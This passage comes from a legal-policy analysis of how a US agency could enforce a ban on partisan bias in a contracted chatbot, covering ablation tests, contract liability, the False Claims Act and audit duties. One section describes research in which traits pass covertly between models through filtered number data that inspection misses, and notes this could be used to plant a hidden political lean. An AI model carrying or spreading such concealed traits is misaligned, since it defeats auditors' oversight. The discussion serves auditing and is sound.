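| Intent | Drafts, internal messages, instructions to raters, testimony | Whoever made the choice |

The score shows unequal treatment, but not that any answer contains a partisan judgment. Suppose the chatbot often cites an agency evaluation in which voucher pupils' maths scores fell. That is a finding, and hiding it to get a more even score would conflict with the duty to be truthful. The agency has a better case if a later evaluation found that more of these pupils finished school and the chatbot never mentions it. To decide between these cases, someone who knows the research would have to read a sample of the answers. Under the June draft, according to Pullin and colleagues, the government could keep its benchmark secret until it cited bias as grounds for action against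 the contractor. It would then have to reveal the benchmark, so the integrator could at least argue about particular answers.

Intent is harder to prove. Suppose the system prompt includes the line "Prefer official evaluations to material from advocacy groups." The integrator wrote it deliberately, and it is a sensible instruction for a government chatbot, but it also happens to favour critics of vouchers, because advocacy groups published much of the research supporting them. To show that the integrator intended this effect, the agency would need something like an internal message in which staff wrote that the line would keep the voucher lobby out. A lawsuit might force the integrator to hand over such a message, but testing the chatbot would not reveal it. Blaming a single employee, as xAI did twice in 2025, might not help the integrator much, since courts usually treat what employees do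 in their jobs as the company's acts.

The agency's biggest problem is that it chose the reports itself. The coalition had asked GSA to make contractors liable only where the agency could connect the violation to the contractor's own configuration, action or omission. The integrator could also cite *United States v. Spearin*, the 1918 Supreme Court decision under which a contractor that follows the government's detailed specifications is not liable for defects in them. It would argue that the index the agency drew up is such a specification. The agency could reply that it ordered a neutral chatbot and left the integrator to decide how to search and use the documents. The integrator's defence would be much stronger if it had emailed the agency before launch to warn that the reports were one-sided.

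### Removing one channel at a time

The integrator can answer the notice with an experiment. It runs the same 1,000 pairs on four versions of the chatbot.

| System prompt | Retrieval | Lean score |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.30 |
| Off | On | 0.28 |
| On | Off | 0.10 |
| Off | Off | 0.08 |

Removing the prompt lowers the score by 0.02 whether retrieval is on or off. Removing retrieval lowers it by 0.20 whether the prompt is there or not. The lean therefore divides neatly:

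0.30 = 0.20 (retrieval) + 0.02 (system prompt) + 0.08 (what remains).

Retrieval accounts for two-thirds of the lean, and the prompt's contribution is small enough that chance might explain it.

Switching retrieval off removes the search software, which the integrator chose, along with the agency's index, and Kim and colleagues changed models' answers by altering only the embedder. It can also lower the score automatically, because if the chatbot declines to answer without documents, those pairs become ties. A better test keeps the search software and swaps in an index with equally good evidence on both sides. If the chatbot then scored 0.11, the agency's choice of documents would account for 0.19 of the original 0.30, and the integrator would have a strong defence.

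Real systems seldom divide so neatly. Imagine that the prompt had also told the model to answer only from the supplied documents, and that without this line the model filled gaps from memory. The scores might then be 0.30 with everything on, 0.16 without the prompt, 0.10 without retrieval and 0.08 without either. Adding the prompt alone to the bare model raises the score by 0.02, and adding the index alone raises it by 0.08. Together they raise it by 0.22, so

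0.22 − 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.12

appears only when both are present. The integrator would say that its instruction did little harm until the agency supplied a one-sided index. The agency would say that its index did little harm until the prompt shut out everything else, and both would be right.

The Shapley value, one convention for dividing such effects, averages what each part adds over every possible order of adding the parts. It assigns 0.08 to the prompt and 0.14 to the index by splitting the shared 0.12 equally. The equal split is a rule for sharing blame, not a test result, so the parties would have to agree on it in the contract.

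### The last 0.08

In the original experiment, a slant of 0.08 remained after the integrator removed its prompt and the documents. Some of this may not come from training, because the grader may be politically biased and the developer's base prompt may still be in place.

Dividing the rest between pretraining and post-training would require access to the base model. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, notes that companies do not normally put base models in products for users. An integrator that reaches the finished model through an API therefore has no base model to test. According to Crowell, the June draft would also have let contractors withhold model weights and trade secrets.

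Even with the base model, a low score could just mean that it had not learned to answer questions. Copies of the model saved after each stage of training, along with the example answers, the ratings and the instructions to raters, would be more informative. Even then, there may be no single correct figure for how much of the lean came from pretraining, because the same ratings could produce a larger lean in one base model than in another.

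The files might not reveal the cause anyway. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a system prompt saying it loved owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything not in the required format and trained a copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The researchers also used language models to inspect the data, but these could not reliably detect the trait.

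This worked when the two models started from the same base model or very similar ones, and generally failed otherwise. The numbers seem to carry traces of the first model's weights that affect only a very similar model. That limits the danger, but developers do train new models on text from their older ones. If an older model leaned against vouchers, a new model trained on its arithmetic exercises might acquire some of that lean. Nobody has shown this for the politics of a large commercial model, although Liu and colleagues found that opinions transferred similarly between smaller models through answers to school mathematics problems.

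A developer that didn't know about such a transfer would not have intentionally encoded anything. But a developer that wanted a partisan model could use the same effect without putting any political sentences in its training files. An auditor should therefore read the training data and also ask which model wrote it and under what instructions.

### From a notice to a lawsuit

On these facts, the agency would probably fail to prove a breach of the ban. It would have a stronger case under the Energy Department's clause, which covers political slant regardless of its cause, though the integrator could still blame the index.

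Correcting the problem would also be awkward. Deleting the integrator's whole prompt would lower the score only to 0.28. The agency controls the index, so only the agency can add the missing research. Without that research, the integrator could reach zero only by adding a deliberate political instruction, such as "give more weight to the arguments for vouchers", which the ban forbids.

Suspension is simpler because GSA's October clause does not require the agency to have a reason. If the agency pays the integrator $100,000 a month for the chatbot, a three-month suspension costs the integrator $300,000 before anyone has decided whether it did anything wrong.

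Termination for cause requires the government to prove a breach. If it can't, standard terms for commercial purchases convert the termination into one "for convenience", and the agency pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping. Suppose the order is worth $1.2 million and moving to another product costs $200,000. After a valid termination for cause, the integrator could owe the full $200,000, which is below the October clause's $300,000 cap. After a termination for convenience, the agency would pay for the move itself. With evidence this weak, the agency's lawyers would probably recommend terminating for convenience.

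The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, creates a much larger risk. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a company is liable only if it knowingly or recklessly made a false claim or statement that was material to the government's decision to pay. The company can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The law also covers subcontractors that cause someone else to submit a false claim. If the developer gave the integrator a false bias score to pass on, the developer could be liable even without a contract with the agency.

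Vought's memo tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to payment, but it does not mention the False Claims Act. The administration was more explicit in a 2026 contract clause on DEI, in which the contractor accepts that compliance is material for the purposes of that Act (quoted in Morgan Lewis, 2026). Winston & Strawn, another law firm, sees the wording as an attempt to eliminate one of the most common defences.

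In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), however, the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make a violation material. If the government keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. An agency that saw the score of 0.30 and then paid three more invoices in full would have weakened its own case.

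An integrator that measured a bad score of 0.30 and reported 0.30 did not make a false statement either. If it had reported 0.05, or denied adding a system prompt, it would be in serious trouble, and an engineer who had seen the real results could start the lawsuit. The law is far better suited to false disclosures than to disagreements about neutrality.

### Vagueness and the First Amendment

The integrator might also argue that the ban is too vague to enforce. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that terms such as "bias" have no formal definition, which gives this administration and later ones wide leeway. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that contractors and "the relatively educated public" should be able to understand the requirements.

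This is a fairly weak constitutional defence. Courts strike down laws that give people no fair warning of what is forbidden, but they tolerate more vagueness when the government is spending money than when it is punishing someone. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court used this distinction to uphold a law under which officials considered "general standards of decency" when they awarded arts grants. The defence is also weaker because a contractor chooses to sign. Ordinary contract law may help the integrator more, because courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. But they make an exception for ambiguities so obvious that the contractor should have asked about them before bidding, and "partisan" might well be one.

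The First Amendment argument concerns viewpoint. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in a story carried by Jewish World Review that the order rules out some left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. The text supports this. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* lists critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism among its objectionable concepts, and has no corresponding list from the right. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump as saying that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. Jain thought that imposing such a view on private companies' products could lead to a First Amendment challenge, depending on how the administration did it.

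The law professor Alan Rozenshtein disagrees. In Lawfare's *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, he argues that the principles are specifications for a product the government is buying. He relies on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on condition that the funded projects did not counsel patients about abortion. But the government may not use its money to control what a company says outside the funded work. The Court struck down a rule that made groups fighting HIV/AIDS adopt a policy against prostitution, and it held that officials could not end a trash-hauling contract in retaliation for the hauler's criticism of them. R Street also thinks a conflict with the First Amendment is unlikely.

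Rozenshtein has the better argument as long as a company can comply by changing only the government's version of its product. A developer can usually do that with a separate system prompt, a different index or a fine-tuned copy. If the only way to comply were to retrain the model everyone uses, the condition would also affect what the company offers the public, and the challenge would be stronger.

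The education agency could enforce the ban in a way that favours one viewpoint, even though the wording does not. Suppose it ended the contract over a score of 0.30 against vouchers but kept a rival chatbot that scored 0.35 in their favour. The integrator could cite the comparison as evidence that the agency was punishing a viewpoint. But it would need the rival's score, and the agency might be the only one with it.

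### The power to stop buying

A sceptic might say that these elements and defences hardly matter because an agency can stop buying. It can let the contract expire, place its next order elsewhere or terminate for convenience, all without proving that the vendor intended a slant or even that the model has one. A vendor that depends on federal customers has good reason to avoid this, even if it would win in court.

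There is little sign that agencies have used this power against political slant. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that the administration had imposed none by March 2026. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had warned the budget office that buying or deploying Grok violated the order, citing the posts about "white genocide" and others that repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. The government nevertheless kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Defense Department platform for more than three million people. No suspension or termination for breaking the principles seems to have become public since then. Outside groups cannot easily make agencies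 act, because the order gives them no rights they can enforce against the government.

A low price can also weaken the threat. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency. Losing that income would hardly deter anyone, and 25% of such an order is about ten cents. A developer that sells at this price probably wants influence or later business, so it would still dislike losing the customer. The threat is much more serious for an integrator that depends on one federal contract.

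The government did cut off one major developer in 2026, but over how its model could be used rather than over partisan answers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told agencies to sever ties with the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes the ruling that officials could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique" of their views.

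That ruling may not be final. Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was also fighting a separate designation in the D.C. Circuit. That court had refused to block the designation temporarily, finding that Anthropic had not shown that its speech was chilled during the case, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The August ruling also does not oblige an agency to renew a contract it no longer wants. Quietly buying elsewhere is much safer legally than campaigning publicly against a company, and harder for the company to challenge because it leaves less evidence of the motive.

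So the sceptic is largely right that the government's leverage is its power to stop buying. But that power is a poor way to get neutral answers. It gives a vendor a reason to please whoever makes the next purchase, which could mean adding the pro-voucher instruction that the ban would forbid. It also wouldn't fix the invented chatbot. If the agency kept its old index but hired a new integrator whose model and prompt had no lean, the score would still be about 0.20.

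### Duties that are easier to check

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article about earlier budget office memos on AI, argues that broad principles need "intermediate instruments" to turn them into procedures that people can follow. In the voucher dispute, four fairly ordinary duties would have met much of that need.

| Duty | How the agency could check it | What it would have revealed | What it could miss |
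|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose system prompts | Compare the filed text with the text that reaches the model | The line preferring official evaluations | A lean from training |
| Log sources | Count the retrieved and cited documents on each side | Mostly critical reports in the voucher answers | Research that was never in the index |
| Give notice of changes | Compare notices with version histories and repeat the test | Whether the lean began with a model update | Changes that the developer did not report to the integrator |
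| Agree tests in advance | Run them before launch and after each change | A score of 0.30 before the public used the chatbot | Subjects outside the test |

Records can mostly settle whether a contractor did these things. They can show whether the integrator filed its prompt, and nobody has to judge its intent. A contractor could file a false prompt, but the False Claims Act can punish that kind of lie. The agency should check the full text that reaches the model, because the instructions that caused Grok's July 2025 posts came from outside the prompt that xAI published.

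GSA's drafts contained some of these duties. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June version would have required a contractor to give at least 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model, which would leave time to test the old version while it was still running. The same draft required a record that auditors could follow from the user's input to the answer, including any retrieval. But the coalition quotes another provision under which audit logs would track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Parents' questions and the agency's reports would both count as government data, and the draft also restricted contractor staff from viewing it. The integrator might therefore have been unable to read the evidence it needed to defend itself. A log of document numbers, which the agency could match to the reports, would avoid much of this conflict.

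The October clause depends more on paperwork. Contractors must show compliance through subcontract terms, attestations from subcontractors and records of due diligence, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. These documents are easy to check and show that a contractor asked its suppliers about the model, but they don't show how the chatbot answers.

The agency would learn more from tests agreed in advance, although a vendor that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. The parties could instead agree on the subjects, grader, passing score and number of repetitions, and have an outside body keep the questions secret. Hickok wants independent evaluation because Vought's memo relies on bias tests that vendors run on their own products. The parties should also specify whether the test includes the agency's index. If the integrator had run the test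 with and without the index before launch, the agency would have known that its own documents caused most of the lean.

None of these duties forbids a political slant. An integrator could disclose an openly partisan prompt and still comply with all four, and the agency would have to decide whether it still wanted the product. But if an agency official wrote the partisan line, disclosing it to the agency would achieve nothing. The prompts, the list of indexed documents and the test results would have to go to someone outside the agency's chain of command, such as its inspector general, or to the public.
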